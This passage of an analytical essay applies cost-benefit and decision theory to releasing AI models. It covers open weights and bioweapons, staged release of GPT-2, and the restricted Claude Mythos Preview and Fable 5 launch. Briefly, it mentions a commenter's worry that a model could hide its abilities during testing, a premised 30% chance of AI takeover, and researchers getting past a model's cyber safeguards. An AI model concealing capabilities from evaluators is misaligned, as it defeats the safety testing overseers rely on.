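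This sum relies on the assumption that the four figures are equally likely. Sunstein calls such assumptions essentially arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think that they are equal. There are also several ways to spread probability evenly over a range, and they give different results.

| Assumption about the chance of disaster | Average chance | Net result |
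|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, equally likely | 0.037% | +$6.3 billion |
| The same three figures or 1 in 100, equally likely | 0.28% | −$18 billion |
| Anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, with each tenfold step equally likely | 0.14% | −$4.5 billion |
| Anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, with each equal interval equally likely | 0.50% | −$40 billion |

The last three rows all favour keeping the model internal, but the first shows that this result depends on giving some weight to the 1 in 100 figure. An analyst who gives it only 9%, and gives the other 91% to a chance of 1 in 10,000, is already at the break-even point.

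Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when every figure in a range supports the same decision, since nobody then has to average them. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. Similarly, if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000, the example release would pass at every point in the range. The method doesn't work when the range includes figures on both sides of 1 in 1,000.

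### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The example has only one possible disaster, which kills a million people. A real catastrophe could be far larger, and the expected loss depends on how quickly the probability falls as the size grows. The table compares two possibilities.

| Deaths | Expected deaths if a disaster ten times as large is 1/100 as likely | Expected deaths if it is 1/5 as likely |
|---|---|---|
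| 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 10 million | 10 | 200 |
| 100 million | 1 | 400 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 800 |
| Total | About 111 | 1,500 |

Leaving out the largest disasters barely changes the result in the middle column, but in the right-hand column the result depends on which disasters an analyst includes. If she leaves out those that kill more than 10 million people, the release has a net gain of $7 billion. If she includes disasters that kill a billion people, it has a net loss of $5 billion, even though the chance of one that large is less than one in a million.

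The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ordinary statistics can produce an extreme version of this problem. Researchers have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, which has thin tails, uncertainty about its width gives the estimated distribution fat tails, meaning that the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. More data helps only slowly, because extreme events rarely appear in it.

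Weitzman combines this with the assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach having nothing. As the possible disasters get worse, that value then grows faster than their probability shrinks. Under his dismal theorem, there is no limit to how much society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future, unless something limits how bad an outcome can be.

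Assuming a worst possible outcome keeps the result finite. Weitzman himself does this by deriving a minimum level of consumption from how much people would pay to avoid death. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1%. The result then depends heavily on a figure for the value of civilisation that nobody knows even roughly.

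Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Fat tails are not enough, as the middle column of the table shows, since its tail is strictly speaking fat too. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if the elasticity of marginal utility exceeds one plus a number that measures how quickly the tail shrinks. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated this number at about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for the very worst. The elasticity would therefore have to be more than 3, but Weitzman usually takes it to be 2.

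History is weak evidence about AI, however, because it includes wars and revolutions but no event that ended civilisation. Nordhaus's other objection, that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies, is more useful for a release decision. The worst outcomes may be irrelevant to a choice that cannot prevent them, however terrible they are. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore consider the marginal risk of catastrophe, meaning how much the release changes that risk.

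In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answers an earlier version of the critique and says he cares more about the basic idea than the particular mathematics. He and Nordhaus agree that analysts have to check whether their results change when they include more extreme outcomes. Standard climate models estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to mild warming, but other curves that fit the mild cases equally well can justify far stricter policies. Analysts of AI don't have a curve even for the mild cases.

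### Very small chances of very large losses

Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman's utility function implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid an infinitesimal risk. For example, it implies that we should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy humanity, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

Expected-value reasoning has a similar problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, whenever the stakes can grow without limit. Suppose a critic says the example release has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing 10 quadrillion future people from living good lives. That is an expected loss of 10,000 good lives, or $100 billion at $10 million each, which is more than enough to rule out the release. A supporter can answer that keeping the model internal has a two-in-a-trillion chance of doing the same. Nobody can test either probability, so the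 decision depends on who asserts the larger one.

One response is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can matter, as Jones's model does with wealth. But near that limit, another billion deaths would make almost no difference to the assessment. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. The result then depends on how the danger is divided. A 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster might consist of 20 separate risks of 1 in 200,000, and a developer could ignore all of them because each falls below the threshold.

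A developer who adopts either remedy must still consider the disaster in the example, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 is larger than many that people already pay to reduce. Writing in Breakthrough Journal, sceptics of AI doom distrust precise-looking probabilities of extinction, but they also want analysts to examine how plausible catastrophes could happen, including through criminals' use of AI.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

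If probabilities are so unreliable, one might prefer a decision rule that doesn't use them. One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will get you either $100 or shot, and option B will get you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the sensible choice.

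The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances, and gave three conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about what she might gain beyond the amount that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious threat can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. He added that the threat must be realistic. According to Hopster, scholars who disagree about almost everything else in this debate accept that requirement. Hopster proposes using precaution when cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

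Under maximin, the example model should stay internal, because a million deaths are worse than going without its benefits. But the example meets only one of Rawls's conditions for using maximin, since the probability is known and people would care about losing $10 billion.

Sunstein argues that this is typical. When all three conditions hold, maximin is trivial, because anyone would give up something of little value to avoid a catastrophe. When a precaution is expensive, the second condition fails. He imagines a technology that might produce $2 billion in net benefits a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which makes sense only if losing $10 million would be dreadful.

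Economists often object that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities, when maximin is meant for people who don't. He would ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by avoiding it. People can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. In the example release, the worst case is a loss of about $10 trillion, and avoiding it means giving up a gain of $10 billion. But someone who thinks the gain is too small to justify the danger is in effect judging that the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000, so her decision still depends on the probability even if she never mentions it.

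In *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein makes his best-known objection to the precautionary principle, that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Suppose the example model could also help doctors contain an epidemic that would otherwise kill a million people. Releasing the model and keeping it internal would then each risk a million deaths. The precautionary principle forbids both, and maximin cannot choose between them. Someone who applies either rule only to the release has decided in advance to ignore the danger of keeping the model internal.

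A narrower principle can avoid some of this. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against catastrophes, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. These are reasons to weigh outcomes with less bias rather than to stop weighing them. *Maximin* adds that some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, which may be the mirror image of a worst case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does.

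### Ambiguity aversion and robust decisions

Many people dislike ambiguity. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both preferences, since the first makes sense only if there are fewer than 30 and the second only if there are more.

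An ambiguity-averse regulator can give extra weight to the worst estimate without ignoring the others. If the chance of disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the example release is worth between +$9.9 billion and −$90 billion. A regulator who gives the worse estimate a tenth of the weight will narrowly reject the release. She can't calculate whether a tenth is the right weight. It also seems odd for her to reject a release she would approve if told the chance was 1 in 2,000, unless the ambiguity is a reason to think the danger is greater. Weitzman doubts that we need ambiguity aversion as an extra principle for catastrophes, because ordinary expected-utility theory already justifies great caution when we don't know how fat the tail is.

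*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for caution than ambiguity aversion. Someone who avoids risk gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are known exactly. In the original example, the chance of disaster is known to be 1 in 10,000, so ambiguity aversion has no effect, but a person who gave the disaster more than ten times its weight in an expected-value calculation would reject the release.

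Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, which starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts test each option under many different assumptions and look for one that does acceptably well under all of them. Suppose the developer could offer a hosted version with strict safeguards that reduce the gain from $10 billion to $6 billion and the chance of disaster by 95%.

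| Chance of disaster without safeguards | Original release | Safeguarded release | Model stays internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +$9.9 billion | +$6.0 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$9.0 billion | +$5.95 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | +$5.5 billion | $0 |
| 1 in 100 | −$90 billion | +$1.0 billion | $0 |

The safeguarded version is better than keeping the model internal in every row, and it is at most $3.9 billion worse than the best option. Compared with the best option, the original release can be $91 billion worse, and keeping the model internal can be $9.9 billion worse. A developer could therefore choose the safeguarded version without deciding which row is correct.

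This method's weakness is that someone still has to choose the rows of the table. If they added a row with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the safeguarded version would lose $44 billion in that row. The best option also depends on how well the safeguards work. If they only halved the chance of disaster, the safeguarded version would lose $44 billion in the table's last row. Robust decision-making is therefore most useful when there is a middle option and good evidence that it works. An open-weight release often has no such option, because users can remove the safeguards.

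### Greenblatt on open weights and biological weapons

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has applied expected-value reasoning to a case in which nearly every number is a guess. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks that releasing them would kill many people in expectation, and that it would probably still do more good than harm. The argument has five premises:

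1. Releasing the weights would cause perhaps 100,000 extra deaths a year in expectation, compared with keeping such models behind good safeguards.
2. The ordinary benefits of having open weights, beyond those of a hosted release, are too small to make up for these deaths.
3. More powerful AI systems will later pose a much greater danger, with roughly a 30% chance that AI takes control from humans.
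4. Open weights reduce that later danger, because outside researchers can study and alter the models, and because people become more aware of what AI can do.
5. The reduction is large enough to outweigh the deaths.

Most of the deaths in the first premise come from a small chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of a worse pandemic.

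For the second premise, he values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, which puts the yearly loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this loss, open weights would have to raise world output by around 0.1% to 1% more than a hosted release of the same model would. He doubts that they do, so the argument up to this point is against the release.

In the third premise, Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people, which is 1.6 billion deaths in expectation. Reducing that figure by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset one year of the extra deaths. If the extra deaths continued for five years, the reduction would have to be one part in 3,200. The fifth premise therefore requires only a very small reduction if one accepts the third and fourth. Someone who expects later AI systems to kill 8 million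 people would need a reduction of one part in 80 to offset a single year.

The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth premise, that open weights reduce the later danger at all. Greenblatt says he won't fully justify the overall benefit, and he acknowledges that open weights may also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. No one could measure an effect of one part in 16,000 on the chance of AI takeover, or even tell whether the release raised or lowered that chance. If the release increased the danger by that amount, the expected death toll would double. Such complex cluelessness is a weak basis for accepting 100,000 deaths a year that are easier to foresee.

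Greenblatt does not advocate release. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks a company that released such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he thinks people whose main worry is AI takeover should not campaign against release, because release is probably good from their point of view and the fight would hurt them politically. He thinks they should instead press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers. He also supports reducing the harm, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

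His view would change if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their models, since open weights would then add less benefit. He also expects open weights to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times. Models may reach that point soon, given Anthropic's November filing about its own threshold for faster AI research.

Several commenters challenged the premises. One argued that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones, which will become dangerous later than large ones. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed and still get most of the benefit by releasing small ones. The reply was that researchers do use fairly large models and will probably move to larger ones, though the benefit is very uncertain. Another commenter pointed out that terrorists could already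 do far more damage than they do, so few seem to be trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities.

Others thought Greenblatt had underestimated the danger. One thought his estimate of a 0.1 percentage point increase was too low. Another worried that a model could hide its abilities during testing, leading a company to release something far more dangerous than it realised. On a second forum, a commenter compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with an estimate, based on the record since 1900, of 2.36 million expected deaths a year from all epidemics. His figure would raise that total by about 4%. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show whether his figure is right.

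Later, more detailed estimates are just as uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He estimates that certain AI capabilities, without further safeguards, would raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. The 14,000 is the median of his simulations and is far below Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000, but the mean is much higher because the range is so lopsided. If his estimates follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities that vary by large factors, the mean rises from about 9,000 to about 79,000. That increase of 70,000 is not far from Greenblatt's estimate.

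The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts. In one scenario, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with a package of safeguards that included closed weights for frontier models and better checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The drop would save 100,000 lives a year if such an epidemic killed about 12 million people on average, but the survey doesn't show how much of it comes from closed weights. Most of the experts also didn't expect AI to match top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but a model had already done so by April 2025.

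*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a similar view about campaigning through a different argument. It argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly once one happens, and that AI would make attacks slightly more effective before it made them vastly more so. A small attack would therefore lead to a ban before a large one could occur. The post acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack first. A ban would also leave existing models in circulation. It would stop developers from publishing new weights, but people would still have copies of the models that made the first attack possible.

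## Waiting, learning and staged release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Waiting keeps open the option to publish later, and the value of that option depends on what people will learn in the meantime. Economists first worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in work on forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

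An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of clearing a forest compares the expected value of farming the land with the expected value of preserving the forest for good. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this comparison omits the extra value of keeping the choice open when more information will arrive before anyone has to decide. Economists call this quasi-option value. People can leave the forest standing for now, find out whether it contains anything valuable, and then decide whether to clear it, but if they clear it first, they destroy whatever was there.

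In a hypothetical example with two periods, a model has a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Each period of use produces a benefit of 10 if the model is benign and a harm of 30 if it is harmful, so the expected value per period of use is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
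| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then publish only if benign | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Offer a hosted model, learn the truth, withdraw it if harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Waiting has an expected value of 8 because it offers an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of finding the danger in time and losing nothing. An analyst who compared publishing now only with never publishing would approve the release, since its expected value is 4 rather than 0. But if the developer can wait, publishing now is a mistake, even for a developer with no special aversion to risk.

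In this example, waiting gives up 2, the average value of the lost period, and learning adds 6, so the net gain is 4. Economists disagree about which number to call the "quasi-option value". Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses the term for the 6, the value of learning once one has decided to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses it for the 4, the net gain from waiting.

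If tests during the delay would expose a harmful model with probability *q*, waiting is worth 2 + 6*q*. That is more than 4 only if *q* is above one third, so a developer that pauses without running useful tests loses a period of benefits for nothing. The OECD makes the same point about forests, and also warns that waiting can itself do irreversible harm. The climate keeps warming while governments wait for better science, and a patient who dies undiagnosed this year cannot benefit from a model released next year.

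There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. An analyst of a model release should probably expect option values to vary as widely, and should not let calculating them distract her from problems in her estimate of the harm.

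### What a hosted release can teach

The hosted release has the highest value in the table because people benefit from the model while the developer learns about it. Its value of 10 depends on the assumptions that the harm appears early enough for the developer to respond and that withdrawing the model stops it.

Withdrawal may stop only part of the harm. Criminals can still use the software flaws they have already found, and a competitor that has trained its own model on the hosted model's answers still has that model. If a share *s* of the harm continues after withdrawal, the hosted release is worth 10 − 6*s*. If *s* is more than a third, the developer would do better to wait, provided it could learn the truth without releasing.

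The harm may also take too long to appear. The next table shows results when withdrawal works perfectly and only the chance that a harmful model's harm becomes apparent in the first period varies.

| Chance that the harm appears in the first period | Value of hosted release | Chance that the model is harmful after a quiet first period |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0% |
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 7 | 11.1% |
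| 10% | 4.6 | 18.4% |

In the last row, a hosted release is worth barely more than publishing the weights. A first year without incident would be weak evidence of safety, lowering the estimated chance of harm only from 20% to 18.4%.

Diffuse harms tend to belong near the bottom of this table. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company knows within days, but if a release costs everyone $10 a year in fraud and checking, analysts may need years of data to notice because of the measurement problems already described.

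Releasing a model to a small group of users first makes a diffuse harm even harder to detect. Suppose the developer of the example release first admits 1% of its users, and fraud shrinks in proportion. Each of the two billion people then loses 10 cents. The sample-size formula that gave 157,000 people per group for a $10 loss gives about 1.57 billion per group for a 10-cent loss. A small trial is therefore close to useless for finding out whether a model makes everyone slightly poorer, although it is a good way to find out whether the model gives some of its users dangerous medical advice.

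This weakens the case for learning by releasing, but it doesn't automatically favour waiting. In this example, waiting does better than a hosted release only if tests beforehand are at least 33 percentage points more likely to expose the harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model writes convincing scam messages, but not how many people will lose money once criminals and banks have both adapted.

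### How fast society should adopt AI

Two economic models lead to nearly opposite conclusions about the best speed of adoption because they are based on different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody knows about yet. If a disaster reveals them, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone has adopted the technology.

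In their numerical illustration, the technology initially has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it will cause one, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology then get stuck with it and suffer damage worth between one and five times their output. By Bayes' rule, the 20% chance falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3.3% after 40. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output from doing so exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck.

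In the model, the best adoption path is slow at first and faster later. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60. The model's formula implies that the faster-improving technology should start to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but finish later. It should finish later because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of the total benefit. When possible damages are small compared with output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

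The 40 and 60 years come from an illustration and are not forecasts for AI. In it, both technologies start out equally good, so the first sectors to switch would gain nothing at first, which explains much of the early delay. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude more generally that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxing use in each sector according to the harm it might do to others. If regulators can't set so many taxes, they can allow the technology where the possible damage is small and forbid it elsewhere until the risk has fallen.

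Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that knowledge arrives with time alone, which he calls "lab learning". Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his reason, which is that the harms of misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess until people actually use AI. In Gans's model, wider adoption makes a harm more likely to come to light, and universal adoption reveals it for certain within one period.

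His assumptions fit the two-period example. If people can give up the model after adopting it, the developer should release it to everyone at once, which has a value of 10, even if the model would lose money on average in the first period. If the developer can learn nothing from release, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. That limit rises to 40% when release reveals whether the model is harmful and the developer can then withdraw it.

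The answer changes if adopters cannot give the model up. With the original 20% chance of harm, the best plan is to release to two-thirds of people first, then to everyone else if no harm appears. This is worth 4.67, compared with 4 for releasing to everyone at once. With a 26% chance of harm, a developer that couldn't learn anything would never release, since each period of use would lose 0.4 on average. If it can learn from use, releasing to just under half of people first is worth about 1.4.

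The table gives Gans's general results. An optimist here is someone who, before learning more, expects the technology to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| How people learn about harm | Adopters can give it up | Adopters cannot give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Learning favours faster adoption | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| Through time or laboratory tests | No effect | Slower for an optimist, no effect for a pessimist |

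Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people about a technology's dangers, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans seems right that nobody will discover AI's effect on schools in a laboratory. But the harms he cites appear slowly, so they don't suit a model in which one period of full adoption resolves all the uncertainty. Three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, economists still could not agree on whether AI had reduced employment among young people. The problem may be worse in schools, because Acemoglu and Lensman think it might be impossible to remove chatbots from them even after it became clear that students were learning less. When harms are both slow and hard to reverse, the best use of Gans's argument is to let some schools adopt AI before others, so that researchers can compare them.

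*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning by use, which is risky because adoption is irreversible, with learning by waiting, which delays benefits that people want soon. It recommends a limit on the pace of development that a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how much risk it likes to take. In hindsight, the paper judges the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models to have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Three years without a catastrophe are good evidence about dangers that would have been quick and obvious, but much weaker evidence about slow ones.

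### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. It published the model in four stages over nine months, from a version with 124 million weights to the full version with 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the stages left time to analyse risks and benefits between releases.

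A staged release differs from the forest example because the developer chooses how much to release as well as when. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can be partial. Each stage of GPT-2's release was irrevocable but left the decision about the next stage open.

When OpenAI published the largest version in November, it reported what it had learned. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible they found the model's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the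 full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

Most of this knowledge came from studies that partners could have done without any public release. Publication itself mainly showed an absence of visible misuse, and it is hard to know how much weight to give that. A spammer who used GPT-2 had no reason to tell anyone, and the detector could not have reliably flagged the spam. Releasing the smaller versions also could not reveal an ability that only the largest one had.

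OpenAI was losing its ability to hold the model back. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of the company. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had not been particularly useful for a model that others could copy so easily, but that it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry mostly took a different approach, testing models and adding safeguards before release instead of holding them back.

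### Monitoring open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, recommended no immediate restrictions on publishing the weights of powerful AI models. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones, and proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew.

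Under the NTIA's position, a government that lets developers publish one model's weights can still restrict the next model. Quasi-option value might seem to favor restricting now, since a government can lift a restriction but nobody can unpublish weights. But if existing models add little risk and danger rises gradually, letting developers publish does little harm and provides information about what is coming. The plan fails if the first clearly dangerous open-weight model appears without warning, or if the government has no power over whoever publishes it.

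That lack of power has since become more important. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open weights. Chinese developers have also taken a large share of downloads. An American rule against publishing weights would not bind Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, even if American officials had monitored its models carefully.

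Some precautions do not depend on being able to withdraw a model. For example, The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyber-related training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. This only partly worked, because according to the report, the model scored less than ten percentage points lower on the company's own hacking test than a similar version without such measures.

Even a partial precaution can be worthwhile when release is irrevocable. Suppose that removing data in the two-period example lowers the benefit of a benign model from 10 to 9 and the damage done by a harmful one from 30 to 20. Publishing the modified model at once is then worth 6.4, compared with 4 for the original. Waiting to learn whether the original model is harmful is still better, at 8.

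### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder names 11 of the partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In one test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while the previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

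Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, states that the decision to withhold the model from the public did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's formal procedure for dangerous models. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have permitted a general release. The company restricted the model after a separate judgement about harms and benefits, because the model's skills would help attackers as well as defenders.

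Anthropic used the delay to develop safeguards. On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, it launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as the first model of this class for general use. Anthropic says that separate AI systems screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a way to bypass all the safeguards at once without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress in a brief test. The partners got Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

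Three days later, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that US export controls had barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. The government had imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. It lifted them on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safeguard that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

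The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly, and that a public launch can reveal a problem within days when the problem is a specific trick that anyone can demonstrate. Withdrawal can also be expensive. For the example release, losing 19 days would cost about $470 million in net gains. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in the report. If those findings are right, the suspension prevented very little harm, and its main benefit was the improved safeguard.

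### A head start for defenders

In the two-period example, the developer waits only to learn. Project Glasswing had another purpose, to let defenders repair software before attackers had an equally good model. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long such a head start should last.

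Their game has three players. An AI company moves first and chooses how many weeks to give defenders a new model before attackers can use it. It can also release the model to both sides at once or to neither. Defenders then race to fix the same software flaws that attackers are trying to exploit, and each side can attempt one step a week. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a tool that exploits it. They can also study a finished patch to work out what it repairs.

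A better model makes each step more likely to succeed. For instance, Landolt and colleagues estimate the weekly chance of building a working attack at 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview. A step with a 26% weekly chance of success takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.8 weeks. Adding the steps for a single flaw gives these average times, which ignore attacks based on finished patches.

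| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers are ready after | Defenders send out a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides speeds both up, but attackers have fewer steps and save more time, so their lead doubles from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. Defenders finish first only when they alone have the model. Their welfare in the game therefore depends mostly on the gap between the two sides' models, and very little on how good the models are.

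The company's payoff is

defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

where one week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw costs defenders 1, and each week of delay costs the company 0.05. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best head start is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27 and defenders' welfare rises by 3.48. The delay costs 1.2, which leaves a net gain of 2.28.

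Landolt and colleagues are more confident that some head start is worthwhile than they are about its length. When they randomly varied the models' estimated abilities, with one flaw to repair, a head start was the best choice in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview. Its usual length with one flaw was only 12 weeks, but the recommended length doubles with two flaws, and real software has thousands.

In the game, attackers have either full access to a model or none. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep its new hacking skills from attackers even after the public launch. If they did, the defenders' head start lasted longer than the 63 days before the launch, so the 168 days don't mean that Anthropic opened the model to the public too early.

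Landolt and colleagues estimated ability with a panel made up of one language model, GPT-5.1, in five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. They asked each role to turn test results into weekly chances of success. Agreement among the five roles is weaker evidence than agreement among five experts, because all the roles can share the same model's mistake. Varying the estimates within the panel's range of disagreement does not correct for a shared mistake.

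The game also covers only one kind of harm. A head start helps with software flaws because defenders can repair them before attackers exploit them. No comparable fix can stop a pensioner from being fooled by a cloned voice, and a few months' warning would do much less to prepare a country for an epidemic.

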